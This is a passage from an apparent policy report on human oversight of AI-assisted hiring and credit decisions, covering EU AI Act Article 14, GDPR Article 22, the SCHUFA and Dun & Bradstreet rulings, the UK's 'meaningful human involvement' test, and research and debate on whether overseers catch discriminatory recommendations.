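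Two of the unfinished standards are directly relevant to Marta's case. One, CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes what appears to be the same draft as setting out methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk. Even with such methods, someone still has to decide what level is acceptable.

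DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment until 7 October. It distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. It also covers overload, how quickly an overseer must react, cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible, and testing for automation bias.

Such testing will be difficult, because, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes, traditional compliance checks don't easily cover effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works by pressing it, but has to watch recruiters at work to find out whether they notice bad recommendations. The result will depend on the recruiters' training and how many CVs they have that day.

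The Commission has not yet published guidelines on what Article 14 requires, though the amended Act obliges it to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. Its draft on which systems are high-risk, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), is non-binding and leaves compliance to later documents. Under that draft, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, adding a person to the process doesn't stop a system from being high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. In the meantime, providers can consult national advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

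### When a score is the decision

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts what the supermarket chain may do. Article 22, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

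If the chain automatically rejects the 889 applicants whom the tool doesn't recommend, Article 22 very probably applies to them. Having Marta sign each rejection wouldn't by itself avoid this, because the EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token gesture doesn't count and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave only a general outline because it considered the details a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

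The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court also noted that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether an exception in national law applied.

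The Court considered how the score affects the decision, not just who signs it, and patients in the UnitedHealth case are asking a US court to do the same. If the ruling extends to recruitment, which the Court hasn't decided, the software company's score could count as the decision even though Marta signs every letter. But the Court gave no figure for "strongly", and how often people agree with a score is as poor a guide as the approval rate for permission prompts. Better evidence would be whether Marta looks at facts that the score leaves out, and what she does when those facts support a different decision.

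The Court added a right to a usable explanation in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A telephone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula alone would not be enough.

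### The UK test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

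If Marta signed 889 rejections without reading the CVs, they would probably count as automated decisions under both tests. The UK wording focuses first on what the person did, while the SCHUFA ruling focuses first on how much weight the score carried. The ruling can also make the company that produced the score responsible. If Marta reads every CV properly but almost always follows the score, she has a good argument for meaningful involvement in the UK, but in the EU the score may still count as the decision.

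The EU and UK differ more in how they treat these decisions. The EU prohibits solely automated decisions of this kind unless an exception applies. The UK now generally permits them, except where they rely on especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Under the UK rules, the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. British applicants are therefore more likely to have a person involved after the decision than before it.

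### Do overseers correct discrimination?

The European Commission's research centre has tested whether overseers catch discriminatory advice. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. The researchers then interviewed some participants and held workshops with them, with experts on fair AI and with policymakers.

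Participants were as likely to follow the generic, discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. According to the EU Policy Lab's (2025) summary, gender bias fell with the fair system but did not disappear.

An earlier summary from the same institution, the EU Policy Lab (2024), says that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, which sounds like the opposite of automation bias. The two accounts are compatible, since people can follow advice seldom and still follow good and bad advice equally often. A simple formula shows the effect. If people follow the advice in a share *f* of cases, whatever its quality, the gap between men and women in the final decisions is

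*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *h*

where *a* is the gap in the AI's recommendations and *h* is the gap people would produce by themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that people follow the advice 40 per cent of the time and would favour men by 10 percentage points on their own. A system that favours men by 20 points gives a final gap of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10, or 14 points. A fair system reduces it to 6. Overseers who ignored the discriminatory system completely would still leave a gap of 10, so in this example choosing a better system does more than the most sceptical oversight.

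Participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. Article 14 gives them the power to override but not the guidance, so they would have to get it from the provider's instructions or their employer. Gaudeul and colleagues studied decisions made for an experiment. A recruiter who has to work with the people she hires might take more care, but she would also face a deadline and be no more able than Marta to see a pattern in single cases.

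### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green, the public policy researcher who proposes institutional oversight, makes the fullest case against rules like these in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful.

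He argues that these policies all rely on a person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, but that people can't do this reliably. They defer to the software when it is wrong, overrule it when it is right, and bring in their own biases, and explanations of the output don't consistently help. If he is right, this safeguard protects hardly anyone.

Green argues that an ineffective oversight rule is worse than none. A government can defend a controversial tool by pointing to the official who has the last word, so the rule legitimises a tool that might otherwise have been unacceptable. The rule also makes the frontline staff who operate the tool a "moral crumple zone", meaning that they take the blame for failures that belong to the people who chose and built it.

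The Commission's experiment provides good support for the premise about people's abilities in hiring, but the premise is too broad as a general claim. The MASAI radiologists often overruled the software, and screening with AI still found more cancers than standard screening.

Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody can observe what governments would have done without oversight rules. It fits Article 22 of the GDPR fairly well, since the restriction no longer applies once a person is meaningfully involved, and an organisation can therefore keep the tool by adding a person. It fits the AI Act less well, because a high-risk system stays high-risk with a person involved and must still pass its Article 9 tests. But a provider could judge a risk acceptable because an overseer is supposed to catch it, and Green's objection would then apply in full.

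### Green's alternative and the replies

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the effectiveness of any human oversight it proposes. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. An employment service that wanted a tool like Marta's would need the kind of evidence Gaudeul and colleagues collected, but from its own caseworkers. Judging by the published findings, it would not be able to show that its oversight works.

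One reply is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person, and the roles listed by Crootof and colleagues support this. An applicant might reasonably want someone to hear her explanation for a two-year gap in her CV, even if recruiters on average are no more accurate than the software. That is a good reason to give her a person to talk to, but not to count that person as a safety measure under Article 9.

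In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) agrees that people are unreliable overseers but would keep them and build distrust into the rules they work under. His principles include making overseers justify their decisions, having several people decide together and limiting how long anyone holds the job. These measures would address carelessness and bad incentives, but Marta still wouldn't see the nine missing women unless someone also gave the overseers figures on the whole applicant pool.

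Institutional review has its own weaknesses. An agency that wants a tool can write a persuasive justification for it, and the people who respond to a public consultation may not resemble the people the tool affects, as happened with the letters about lung allocation. Approval also comes before the system is used for real decisions, so someone has to keep checking it afterwards.

Green's proposal covers governments, and the supermarket chain has no legislature to ask for approval. The AI Act comes closest to such a review in its rule that employers must inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The rule doesn't require the representatives' consent, and the job applicants are not yet employees.
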